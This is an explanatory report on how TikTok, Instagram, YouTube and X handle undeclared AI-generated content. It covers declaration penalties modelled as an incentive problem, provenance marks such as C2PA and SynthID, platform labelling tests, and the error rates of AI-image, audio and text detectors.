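TikTok may label a post, restrict its reach or remove it, according to Rodrigue. In August 2026, X did not require users to declare AI-generated content, so it did not penalize them merely for not declaring it.

The Chinese platform Xiaohongshu announced on 13 February 2026 that it would restrict the distribution of AI content that users had not labelled. It acted after users complained about realistic videos made with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 model, some of which impersonated public figures. Dou (2026) reports in *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* that the Cyberspace Administration had just announced action against more than 13,420 accounts that misled the public with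 untagged AI content, and the removal of more than 543,000 items.

Meta's December enforcement restricts whole accounts as well as single posts. Harrison Dupré reports that Meta will stop recommending an account to people who don't follow it if the account keeps posting unlabelled AI content. Losing those recommendations probably matters more to a professional creator than a restriction on any one post.

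### When declaring pays

Whether these penalties are large enough depends on how often the platform detects hidden AI use and how much the label costs. The model by Wu and colleagues puts these quantities into one comparison. A creator who has used AI should declare when

f·v ≥ β(f·k·v − p) + (1 − β)v

The left side is what the creator earns by declaring. The right side is the average of two outcomes, being caught and getting away with it, weighted by how likely each is. The platform's commission and the cost of production are the same either way, so they cancel out. The symbols mean:

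- *v* is the value that viewers place on the AI-made content when it has no label, on a scale where human-made work is worth 1.
- *f* is the share of that value that survives an AI label, which differs between creators.
- β is the chance that the platform's checks classify an item correctly, and so the chance that they catch hidden AI use.
- *k* is the further share of value that survives when viewers learn that the creator hid the AI use.
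- *p* is the platform's penalty, on the same scale as *v*.

Suppose a creator's AI video is as good as human work (*v* = 1), but viewers would value it only 60% as much if it were labeled (*f* = 0.6). The platform's checks catch 60% of hidden AI use, and getting caught reduces the labeled value by a further fifth (*k* = 0.8). Declaring earns 0.60. Hiding earns 0.48 if caught and 1 if not, an average of 0.69, so the creator hides. A penalty of 0.3 for getting caught lowers that average to 0.51, so the creator declares.

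Solving for *f* gives the point at which a creator switches:

f = [(1 − β)v − βp] / [v(1 − βk)]

With these values and no penalty, the cut-off is 0.4/0.52, or 0.77. Only creators who would keep more than 77% of their audience's regard under a label have a reason to declare. With a penalty of 0.3 it falls to 0.22/0.52, or 0.42. The same formula shows how much depends on detection (*v* = 1 and *k* = 0.8 throughout):

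| Chance of being caught | Cut-off with no penalty | Cut-off with a penalty of 0.3 | Penalty at which every AI user prefers to declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 2.33 |
| 60% | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0 | 0.11 |

Wu and colleagues assume that β is above one half, but the same calculation applies to a creator's choice between hiding and declaring when β is lower. When β is 30%, full honesty requires a penalty worth more than twice the value of the post. A platform can't take that much from a single post, so it would have to penalize the creator's other posts or income.

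If the platform removes each detected post and imposes no further sanction, a creator who is caught earns nothing. Declaring is then at least as profitable as not declaring whenever *f* is at least 1 − β, that is, when the share of value lost to the label is no greater than the chance of being caught.

### The price of owning up

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) examines how an authority that catches only some offenders can get them to report themselves. Suppose it catches one in five and fines each of them 1,000 dollars, so the expected fine is 200 dollars. If offenders can report themselves and pay 200 dollars, or slightly less, they will do so, and breaking the rule remains about as unattractive as before. The authority saves the effort of finding those who come forward, and people who dislike risk exchange an uncertain large fine for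 a certain small one.

The creator's choice has the same structure. Rearranged, the condition for declaring becomes:

(1 − f)v ≤ β[(1 − f·k)v + p]

The left side is the value lost when the content is labeled as AI-generated. The right side is the expected loss from not declaring it. Declaration works when the left side is no greater than the right.

A platform doesn't control how much creators lose by declaring AI content, because that depends on how viewers react. A tax office can reduce the fine for people who come forward, but YouTube cannot make viewers like AI videos. It can raise the chance of detection, raise the penalty for not declaring, or make the label less off-putting. It could also reward declared posts with extra reach, though many viewers would object.

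Kaplow and Shavell's scheme also depends on timing. People who report themselves pay less, while those who keep quiet and get caught pay the full sanction. Instagram offers nearly the same terms after detection as before it, because a creator can restore a restricted post by adding the label. If restoration were instant and complete, hiding would earn β·f·v + (1 − β)v. That is more than the f·v from declaring for anyone whose audience minds the label at all, so it would always make sense to hide first and declare when caught. Creators have reason not to do this because a post loses reach in the meantime and repeated offences put the whole account at risk.

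YouTube's design has a similar weakness. The loss of trust, *k*, matters only if viewers can tell that the platform caught the creator. TikTok's label shows when a creator applied it. According to the audit, YouTube's label looks the same whether the creator or the platform applied it, so *k* is effectively 1. YouTube also has no penalty for a first offence, so the cut-off rises to 1 whatever the detection rate, and the model predicts that no creator whose audience minds the label would declare.

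In 2025, the bulk AI accounts on TikTok declared about four posts in ten, although TikTok's own labels appeared on only about one in a hundred. Their audiences may have come for AI content and not minded the label, or their owners may have feared losing the account. Some people also follow rules without weighing the consequences. The model is therefore better at predicting how declarations respond to a change in penalties than how many people will declare.

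Meta notifies creators before publication if their file contains signs of AI use. This may work on users who don't weigh the consequences of declaring, such as those who forget, because the notice appears when declaring is easiest. It also shows users who want to conceal AI use which files would be detected, and some will remove the marks and try again.

### Which penalty suits the platform

Platforms set penalties in their own interest, and in the model the most profitable penalty changes as AI content improves. When AI content is only moderately valuable, the platform sets the penalty just high enough to stop all concealment. When AI content is more valuable, a penalty that high would also drive away content that earns the platform money, so the platform tolerates some concealment. When AI content is more valuable still, the most profitable penalty is zero.

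Wu and colleagues illustrate their results with a 30% commission, human production costs of 0.5, β = 0.6 and *k* = 0.8. Suppose also that *f* is spread evenly across creators, as the model assumes, and that AI halves production costs and makes content exactly as good as human work. With no penalty, 51% of creators work without AI, 26% use it and hide it, and 23% use it and declare it. With the best penalty, about 0.11, nobody hides AI use, 64% work without AI and 36% declare it. Only about half of the concealers start declaring their AI use, and the rest stop using AI.

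The best penalty rises to 0.31 when AI content is 1.3 times as good as human work, stays there until about 1.9 times, and then drops to zero. A platform that relaxes its rules as AI improves might therefore be acting in its own interest, even if it says it is doing so because it trusts its creators.

Wu and colleagues also compare a declaration rule with detection alone, and find the rule more profitable for the platform only when AI's quality and its cost advantage are both moderate. In their worked example, where AI and human content are of equal quality, the rule raises the platform's profit by about 5% and cuts creators' combined profit by about 11%. Once AI content is more than roughly a third better than human work, the platform earns more without the rule. When the rule is less profitable, a platform legally required to ask for declarations, as in India, has reason to do little about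 the answers.

In the model, platforms also have little reason to pay for better detection. Under a declaration rule, better detection doesn't change the platform's profit while the penalty deters all concealment. Once some creators hide their AI use, better detection lowers profit, because each extra catch puts a label on content that earned more without one. Wu and colleagues leave out some pressures that favor better detection, such as fines, advertisers' concerns and viewers who leave because they no longer believe what they see.

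### Adding the cost of wrong flags

The model makes punishment easier for the platform than it would be in practice. It uses one number, β, for both kinds of content, so a detector that catches 60% of AI items also clears only 60% of human-made ones. In the earlier example, with 800 human-made and 100 AI-generated items left undeclared, that detector would flag 320 human-made items and 60 AI-generated ones, so only 16% of its flags would be right. The model hides this problem by assuming that appeals are free and always succeed, which means someone who never uses AI earns the same however bad the detector is.

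The assumption of equal error rates matters little for the first part of the analysis. A creator who has used AI cares only about the chance of being caught, so the cut-offs in the table still hold if β stands for the detection rate alone. Real platforms can also set a detection threshold that flags far fewer human-made items than β = 0.6 implies, but they will then miss more AI-generated ones.

Free appeals matter more. Suppose that when a wrong flag isn't reversed, the platform treats the creator exactly like a concealer, with a label, a loss of trust and a penalty. With *f* = 0.6, *k* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.3, human-made work worth 1 then earns 0.18, a loss of 0.82. If half of wrong flags stand, human creators lose about 2% of their revenue on average when the platform flags 5% of human-made items, and about 16% when it flags 40%, the error rate that the model implies. The loss is also uneven,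 since most creators lose nothing and a few lose most of a post's value.

Wrongly flagging human-made work weakens the penalty's deterrent effect. When the penalty rises from 0 to 0.3, a concealer loses 0.18 on average, because the platform catches 60% of concealers. If half of the wrongful flags stand, a human creator loses an average of 0.0075 when the platform wrongly flags 5% of human-made items, and 0.06 when it wrongly flags 40%. The deterrent depends on the difference between the concealer's loss and the human creator's, so a third of it disappears at the 40% error rate.

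Wrong flags also affect how truthfully people who didn't use AI declare their work. Before posting, few of them would benefit from falsely declaring AI use to avoid a wrong flag. With the 5% error rate and the same share of flags not overturned, it benefits only creators who would keep about 99% of their value under a label. After a wrong flag, the false declaration that restores a post on Instagram is much more attractive, because in this example it recovers 60% of the post's value at once. A review could recover all of it, but if reviews take so long that the post loses its audience, the false label recovers more. A platform that wants truthful declarations from people who didn't use AI therefore has to make its reviews fast, and fast reviews cost money, unlike a penalty.

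## Checking files for marks left by AI tools

When a creator answers No or doesn't answer, the platform can check the file itself for evidence. AI companies mark their output in several ways, and the marks differ in how easily they are lost and how much they prove.

### What each mark proves

Plain metadata is text stored in a file alongside the picture or sound, where cameras also record the date and the lens. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, maintains a metadata field called Digital Source Type. Meta's image generator writes "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" into this field, meaning that an AI model made the picture. Reading the field takes almost no computing, but anyone with a free metadata editor can delete the value or add it to a genuine photograph. Its presence therefore proves only that some program wrote it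 there, though it is still useful evidence because few people have a reason to add it falsely.

A signed content credential records how a file was made and lets a platform detect tampering. Under the C2PA standard, the AI tool writes this record, called a manifest. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if the content changes, adds the hash to the manifest and signs the result with a secret cryptographic key. A platform recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a certificate from an issuer it trusts. If both match, the platform knows that the key's holder made these statements about exactly this content. The signature doesn't prove that the statements are true, and the platform can't do this check if someone has removed the manifest.

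An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID slightly alters the pixels of an image or of a video's frames, in a pattern that people can't see but a detection model can recognise. There are also versions for audio and text, and the text version slightly biases the AI model's choice of words. Because the pattern is spread across the whole picture, it can survive compression that would invalidate a manifest. The detector's result is a statistical judgement, and a platform can use the detector only if the watermark's owner provides access. A positive result is strong evidence that a generator using SynthID produced at least some of the pixels. It may reveal little about the original image, because a real photograph can also carry the watermark if someone used the generator for a small retouch.

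A platform doesn't need a mark to identify content made with its own AI tools, because it ran the model and can keep a record. YouTube, for example, can identify videos that creators made with Veo or Dream Screen inside its service. Such records are the most reliable evidence, but they cover few uploads and may not help if someone downloads a file and uploads it again. In 2024 Instagram said it would label pictures that people had made with Meta's tools, downloaded and then uploaded. Recognising such a picture generally requires a mark that survives both steps.

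| Mark | What its presence shows | How it commonly gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain metadata | Some program recorded AI use | Saving, editing or uploading the file |
| Signed credential (C2PA) | A known key holder recorded AI use for this exact content | The same, and any change to the content without a new signature |
| Invisible watermark | A particular generator produced at least some of the content | Heavy editing or deliberate removal |
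| Platform's own record | The platform's own tool made or altered the content | The file leaves the platform |

### Why platforms read marks first

Reading a mark takes little computation, and the result is almost always right for a file that came straight from a generator. A classifier has to process the content of every upload, and it produces a score that the platform may be unable to explain to the creator. These differences help explain why YouTube lets creators remove a label that came from its detection system, but not one based on C2PA metadata indicating that a video is "fully generative AI".

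Checking for marks before running the classifier also lowers its precision, just as more honest declarations do. If half of the 100 undeclared AI-generated items in the earlier example carry readable marks, the classifier has only 50 left to find, and 40 of its 80 flags are wrong.

Overall the platform still does better, catching 90 AI-generated items instead of 80 with the same 40 wrong flags. But it should handle the marked posts separately from those the classifier picked out. Restricting the 50 marked posts would harm almost nobody who had answered truthfully, while restricting the classifier's 80 would punish 40 people who used no AI.

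### The upload test of September 2026

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how consistently platforms act on marks. They asked ten AI tools for a "hyperrealistic" image or video of a person walking down the street and got 17 files, because some tools offered only one format. Using four free checking tools, they found machine-readable marks in 15 of the files. On 21 September 2026 they posted the files publicly from an empty account, and 24 hours later recorded which posts had received an automatic label. YouTube took only the eight videos, so there were 59 uploads.

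The two files without machine-readable marks came from Luma and had only a visible watermark. The last column leaves them out.

| Platform | Labelled, all uploads | Labelled, uploads with machine-readable marks |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
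| Total | 36 of 59 (61%) | 34 of 52 (65%) |

Instagram labelled Luma's image and YouTube labelled its video, so both platforms probably used a classifier or recognised the visible watermark in at least some cases. Because the test measures everything a platform does automatically, a platform may be worse at reading marks than the table suggests.

All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini, whose files carried plain metadata, a C2PA credential and SynthID. They labelled only one of seven uploads from the Chinese tool Kling. The metadata in Kling's files had a field marked "AIGC", apparently the format that China's national standard prescribes, and the C2PA checker could not read the files. Yet three of the four platforms labelled a video from another Chinese tool, HappyHorse, that had the same field.

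Platforms did not always label files with valid credentials either. TikTok names C2PA metadata as one of its detection methods, but it did not label four files whose credentials the C2PA checker had verified, including both files from OpenAI. YouTube also names C2PA, but it missed the videos from OpenAI and Grok. X discloses no detection method, but it labelled the files from OpenAI, Gemini and Runway as well as those from its own Grok.

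These rates are rough. YouTube's is based on eight videos, so one more label would have raised it by 12 percentage points. If those videos were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 25% to 90%. The researchers used a single account and nearly the same prompt throughout, and a platform might have added labels after the first day. Six of Instagram's 14 labels also appear to have been visible only to viewers who opened the post's description.

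The test's design limits its findings more than its sample size does. The researchers uploaded files with their marks intact, which are the easiest to detect, so labelling rates for ordinary AI uploads are probably lower. They uploaded no genuine photographs, so the test can't measure how often the same systems label human-made work as AI-generated.

### Earlier tests and incompatible formats

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test in March 2026. Its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram did better than in Indicator's first test, in October 2025.

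Much of the variation came from platforms and AI tools using different formats. According to IPTC, Meta's tool recorded AI use in plain metadata, while OpenAI and Google put the same vocabulary inside C2PA manifests and followed different versions of the standard. LinkedIn seemed to read C2PA but not plain metadata, and Instagram seemed to do the reverse. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's more complex manifests. IPTC recommends that every AI tool write both kinds of mark, which would be a simple fix and wouldn't require the platforms to agree on a format.

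Instagram seems to have improved a great deal since then. The overall rates aren't comparable because the September test used ten tools, but five of its files came from the three companies in Indicator's test, and Instagram labelled all five. It would be very unlikely to do that if it still caught only 14%. The most likely explanation is that Instagram has begun to read C2PA data.

YouTube, by contrast, appeared to get worse. In March it labelled everything from OpenAI, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video it received. One video isn't enough to establish a decline, and the researchers made it through OpenAI's developer site, which may mark files differently from the consumer app.

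### How marks disappear without any intent to deceive

Some people remove marks deliberately, but ordinary handling also destroys many. Mantzarlis (2025) found in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform stripped the metadata that many services rely on. Cropping also defeated the labels. A screenshot is a new file with none of the original's metadata.

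Platforms themselves remove marks on a much larger scale. They compress uploads into several sizes and often discard metadata, partly to save space and partly to protect users, since a photograph's metadata can reveal where it was taken. Compression also changes the content, so the hash in a C2PA manifest no longer matches. To give the compressed file a valid credential, the platform would have to sign a new manifest.

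After their upload test, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, where the platforms allowed it, and repeated the four checks. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still detect, which were probably watermarks in the pixels.

Losing the mark also makes users' declarations less reliable. Someone who downloads a convincing AI video from Instagram and reposts it on X may believe it is real, and so not declare it. The mark that could have corrected this mistake disappeared when the first person uploaded the file. Unless X can read a surviving watermark, it has to rely on a classifier, even though the AI company marked its output properly and neither user lied.

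TikTok handles this better than the other three platforms. It consistently wrote its own AI labels into the files that the researchers downloaded, both as metadata and as C2PA credentials, so another platform could read them. But a wrong label would stay in the file too. California's AB 853 will put some pressure on the other platforms from January 2027, because it restricts the removal of provenance data.

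### When a true mark produces a wrong label

The opposite error occurs when a mark survives and the platform infers more AI use from it than the mark supports. Meta made this error with its "Made with AI" label in 2024. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled 'Made With AI' When They're Not* (2024) includes a photograph of the Galata Tower in Istanbul that received the label because a speck of dust had been retouched.

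PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) describes a test on a beach photograph. Removing a speck with Generative Fill, a Photoshop tool that replaces a selected area with AI-generated content, triggered the label. Two older Photoshop tools could achieve the same result without triggering it. When PetaPixel copied an edited picture into a blank document and saved it again, the label no longer appeared. The two versions looked the same, so the label must have depended on the metadata.

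The photographers had not broken any declaration rule, because Instagram did not yet require declarations for still images. Meta later changed the label's wording to "AI info", which was less accusatory, but continued to rely on the same marks.

Similar complaints returned in 2026. According to gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, users found an "AI Content" label on photographs they had edited with ordinary tools, including Canva's background remover, while some AI-generated pictures went unlabelled. The cause isn't clear. Instagram may be misreading metadata from the editing software, or using a classifier that labels pictures as AI too readily. Uploading the same picture with and without its metadata would help to separate the two explanations, as PetaPixel's copied file did in 2024.

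Changing a classifier's cut-off reduces mislabelling only if the classifier caused it. Suppose that one in fifty of the 800 human-made items in the earlier example had been retouched with a tool that writes an AI mark. A platform that labelled every marked file would mislabel those 16 items, as many as the stricter cut-off did, and adjusting the classifier would not reduce that number.

Fstoppers, a photography site, argues in *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* that such a check "flags the honest and misses the deceiver". That goes too far, since Instagram labelled most of the files in the September test. But the site is right that this error falls on photographers who left their metadata in place, since anyone who strips it avoids the label.

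The consequences of this error have also become more serious. In 2024 a misread mark led to an unwanted label on a photographer's work, but under Meta's December 2026 rule it could stop a post from being recommended. Harrison Dupré reports that Meta does not require labels on images with minimal edits, so a photographer who removed a speck of dust should be safe. To apply that exemption, Meta has to know how much the AI tool changed.

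More specific marks can help platforms avoid some errors. IPTC's vocabulary has one value for content that a model generated entirely and another for a composite that includes AI-generated elements. A platform that uses this distinction can avoid treating a retouched photograph as a synthetic one. YouTube does roughly this when it reserves permanent labels for fully generated videos. But the composite value covers both a photograph with a speck of dust removed and one with a crowd added to an empty square. The platform could ask creators of composite files what the tool changed, ideally before publication, when Meta already warns some users that it has found signs of AI. Photographers could then explain their edits before losing any of their audience.

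## Measuring how often a classifier is wrong

When a file has no readable mark, the platform relies on its classifier, whose error rates vary widely with the type of content and the test setup.

### How a classifier turns content into a score

Developers train a classifier on examples labelled as human-made or AI-generated, adjusting it until its scores separate the two groups. The classifier then gives each new file a score, usually between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the file resembles the AI-generated examples. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that AI made the file, because that chance also depends on how common AI-generated files are among those checked and on how similar the file is to the training examples.

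Many image classifiers detect faint regular patterns that generators leave when they scale a picture up to its final size. For text, GPTZero measures how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies across the text, while Pangram uses a neural network trained on human and AI writing. Some researchers now ask a general-purpose model, such as Gemini or GPT, whether AI produced the file.

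*Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that Meta built for posts on its own platforms. It pairs an image model with a small language model, so it can also use the words in a post. The team trained it partly on 200,000 posts, which it labeled as AI-generated if their text or comments used terms such as "AI art" or "Midjourney" (an image generator), or if an earlier version of the model had suggested an AI-related keyword. It labeled all other posts as human-made, and people then confirmed clusters of similar posts. An AI picture that no commenter recognized as AI-generated could therefore have entered the training data labeled as human-made.

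### What moving the cut-off does

Admissions essays show the effect of the cut-off on real writing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted to an American master's programme since 2020. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so nearly every flag on an essay from 2020 to 2022 must be a false positive. Both tools label each essay "AI", "mixed" or "human", and GPTZero adds a confidence level, so a user can choose how much evidence to require.

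| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged, 2020–22 | Applicants with at least one wrongly flagged essay, 2020–22 | Essays flagged in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% | 29% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% | 33% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% | 45% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% | 54% |
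| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% | 23% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% | 35% |

Nobody knows which of the 2025 essays AI wrote, so the last column is not a detection rate, but it does show how many fewer essays a stricter cut-off flags. GPTZero's loosest setting flags nearly twice as many recent essays as its strictest, but produces roughly ten times as many false positives. Each applicant submitted at least five essays, so the risk of a false positive is several times higher for an applicant than for a single essay. The risk also adds up for someone who posts every day.

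Changing a detector's cut-off can matter less than deciding whether "mixed" counts. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) raised Pangram's cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 on abstracts of academic papers from 2023 to 2025. The share of published abstracts it flagged fell only from 15.8% to 14.9%, and the share of lightly AI-edited versions from 85% to 80%. Few texts scored between the two cut-offs, so a small change to this cut-off would do little to reduce a platform's false positives.

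### Why "99% accurate" says little

Accuracy is the share of all items that a classifier gets right, and it depends heavily on the mix of items in the test. In the earlier example of 900 undeclared uploads, 100 of them AI-generated, the platform's checks were right about 840, an accuracy of 93%. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 89% on the same uploads. The stricter cut-off would raise accuracy to 94%, even though it doubled the misses.

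Even when the mix of human-made and AI-generated test items is fixed, accuracy doesn't determine the false-positive rate. If a vendor tests its tool on 500 items of each kind and the tool makes ten errors, the vendor can advertise 99% accuracy. The false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if all ten errors are missed AI-generated items, to 2%, if all ten are human-made items wrongly flagged. At 2%, the tool would wrongly flag 16 of the 800 honest uploads in the example.

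Researchers often use other summaries, which have their own problems:

- AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI item scores higher than a randomly chosen human-made one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It averages over every possible cut-off, including ones no platform would use.
- The equal error rate is the false-positive rate at the cut-off where that rate equals the share of AI items missed. A tool with an equal error rate of 10% wrongly flags one human-made item in ten at that cut-off.
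- Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of human-made items that the tool clears. It treats both errors as equally bad.

For a platform, the most useful measure is the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The tester sets the cut-off so that, say, 1% of human-made items score above it, and measures the share of AI items that do. The platform learns how much AI content it can catch for a given amount of harm to honest users.

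In *LAION-Mobile* (2026), von Stryk and Keuper tested twelve academic image detectors this way. Most of the detectors' developers had reported AUCs of 0.94 or higher. On 10,000 images from a 2026 competition, 6,390 of them AI-generated, the best AUC was 0.62. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best detector caught 3.8% of the AI images, and at 5% it caught 13.5%. Random scoring would catch 1% and 5%.

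A cut-off that produces 1% false positives on one set of photographs may produce far more on another. The same researchers applied two cut-offs for a detector called UnivFD to 9,115 smartphone photographs, choosing each cut-off at the equal error rate on a different set of test images. UnivFD wrongly flagged 0.2% of the photographs with the cut-off based on images from an older type of generator, and 39% with the one based on the 2026 images. The first cut-off is no use to a platform, because UnivFD detected essentially none of the newer AI images with it.

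### Images that people really share

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *WildAIGC-Bench* from 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, most of them alongside claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. For each AI image, a human reviewer confirmed evidence of AI use, such as a creator's admission or a published investigation. The researchers tested 24 models. The image detectors used a cut-off of 0.5, and the other models gave a yes-or-no verdict. The table gives the balanced accuracy of six of the models on this test and on eight other public benchmarks.

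| Model | Type | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Balanced accuracy, this test | Balanced accuracy, eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | Image detector | 1.7% | 23% | 61% | 95% |
| B-Free | Image detector | 3.1% | 36% | 67% | 87% |
| FakeVLM | Specialist image-and-language model | 49.5% | 67% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | General-purpose model | 1.7% | 41% | 69% | Not reported |
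| Kimi-K3 | General-purpose model | 3.1% | 57% | 77% | Not reported |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | General-purpose model | 1.6% | 60% | 79% | Not reported |

FakeVLM had the highest detection rate of all 24 models, but it flagged half the real photographs as fake. At false-positive rates just below 2%, models detected between 23% and 60% of the fakes.

The image detectors scored far lower here than on the other benchmarks. The difference between clean and shared files doesn't fully explain the drop, because several of the other benchmarks also use pictures from social media, and PE-518 scored 91% on one of them. Many of those benchmarks take their AI images from accounts that openly share AI work. Yu and colleagues instead looked for images that had attracted a correction, a report or an admission, which probably makes their set harder than the average AI upload. A platform should therefore expect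 to catch a larger share of AI images overall than these rates suggest, but perhaps not a larger share of the most harmful fakes.

The general-purpose models may also have had an unfair advantage. Kimi correctly flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly by using the fact that the sign had survived the fire. Some models' training data may have included the debunked images. Neither advantage would help with a fake image of an event that happened the same morning.

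Adding a second classifier is of limited help. On 96 of the 600 AI images, at least three quarters of the models of every type were wrong. Flagging an image when either of two models classified it as fake improved balanced accuracy in only 103 of 188 pairings, because it also increased false positives.

Konstantinidou and Papadopoulou (2025), in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, found that detectors with excellent benchmark results performed poorly on images from major social platforms. They raised AUC by about 27% on average by changing how the detectors were designed and trained, so some of the gap is fixable.

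Commercial tools are harder to compare, because few outsiders test them on large samples. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five of them for the news-rating company NewsGuard, using 15 authentic photographs connected with the Iran war and counting a score of 50% or more as a flag. Hive and Sightengine flagged none, AI or Not flagged one, ZeroGPT three and ScamAI six. ScamAI's website claims 95.3% detection accuracy. With so few photographs, a tool that flagged none could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 18%, and ScamAI's true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. Still, a tool that wrongly flagged 5% of war photographs would be very unlikely to flag six of 15.

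Hive and Sightengine were also the worst at spotting photographs that the reporters had altered heavily with AI. Sightengine caught five of 15, while AI or Not caught all 15.

### What a platform's own classifier achieves

Meta's figures for its classifier look much better than the results on circulating fakes. Yang and colleagues report a precision of 89% and a detection rate of 85% on posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. They don't give a false-positive rate, but it would be about 2% if about 15% of the test posts were AI-generated, the same share as in the training data.

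These are the company's own numbers, and the way it labelled the test posts inflates the detection rate. The team used the same shortcut as for training, so most of the AI posts in the test were ones whose text, comments or keywords revealed that they were AI-generated. An AI post that nobody had recognised counted as human-made. Under a declaration rule, the classifier must find the AI posts that their creators did not declare, and it surely catches fewer than 85% of those.

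Cost also limits which classifiers a platform can run. Meta scores millions of posts a day with a small model that runs on four servers' worth of specialised chips. The models that do best in outside tests are often larger. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) put the cost of checking 1,000 texts of about 750 words with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 27 dollars, or 27,000 dollars for a million posts of that length.

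### Video and audio

There is little independent evidence on how accurately tools detect AI-generated video. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), which introduces a new benchmark, calls video detection underdeveloped compared with image detection. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports on more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen tools. Only a few of the tools could analyse video, and their results were mixed, though they did well on real recordings. The newspaper published no error rates.

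Meta's classifier normally uses a single frame of each video, which can't show unnatural movement. When Yang and colleagues gave it four frames, its results improved only slightly, with precision rising from 88.6% to 89.8% and the detection rate from 85.3% to 86.1%.

Audio results depend heavily on where the recordings come from. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), from the detection company Neural Defend, reports that the company's models made three errors on the 4,524 files of an October 2026 leaderboard run by Podonos, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and no missed fakes. Podonos keeps the correct answers private, so companies can't train their tools on them, but its test uses modern voice-cloning audio, not clips from social media.

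Neural Defend's companion paper, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), reviews tests on rougher audio. On fake speech collected from social media in 14 languages, eleven academic detectors had equal error rates of 40% to 50%, close to chance. The best of eight commercial detectors reached 89% accuracy on audio that circulated in 2024. Commercial tools are probably better now, and academic detectors were always weaker, so the leaderboard's winners might do well on social-media audio, but they would need to be tested on it.

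Human reviewers would not necessarily do better. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged 35,532 clips. They mistook 36% of the real recordings for fakes, up from 27% in 2021, while an automated detector classified about 94.5% of all clips correctly.

### Text

Text detectors have improved much more than the others, at least on English passages of several hundred words. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial tools and one open-source tool. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's brief of the same name (2025), the test matched 1,992 human passages from six genres, including news, novels and restaurant reviews, with AI-written ones. Chicago Booth, the researchers' business school, reports that all three commercial tools kept false positives below 1%. GPTZero, one of the tools tested, objects that the researchers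 read the wrong field in its output, and says it beat Pangram, another of the tools, when it reran the test.

Later outside tests support the low false-positive rates but not GPTZero's claim to first place. Desai and colleagues combined 24 public collections of texts. Pangram's tool did very well, but one member of the team works for Pangram. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, tested three tools on passages of about 500 words, all published before 2022, by 99 established authors. Karr and colleagues used abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

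| Test | Tool | Human-made sample | Cut-off | False-positive rate | Detection rate, text written entirely by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 9,687 English texts | At least half judged AI | 0% | 97% |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 9,687 English texts | At least half judged AI | 0.01% | 97% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2 | 495 passages | Verdict of "AI" | 0% | 100% |
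| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 495 passages | Verdict of "AI" | 0% | 99% |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 495 passages | Verdict of "AI" | 4% | Over 99% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram 3.2 | 306 abstracts | Score of 0.5 | 0% | 97% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 306 abstracts | Score of 0.5 | 0% | 84% |

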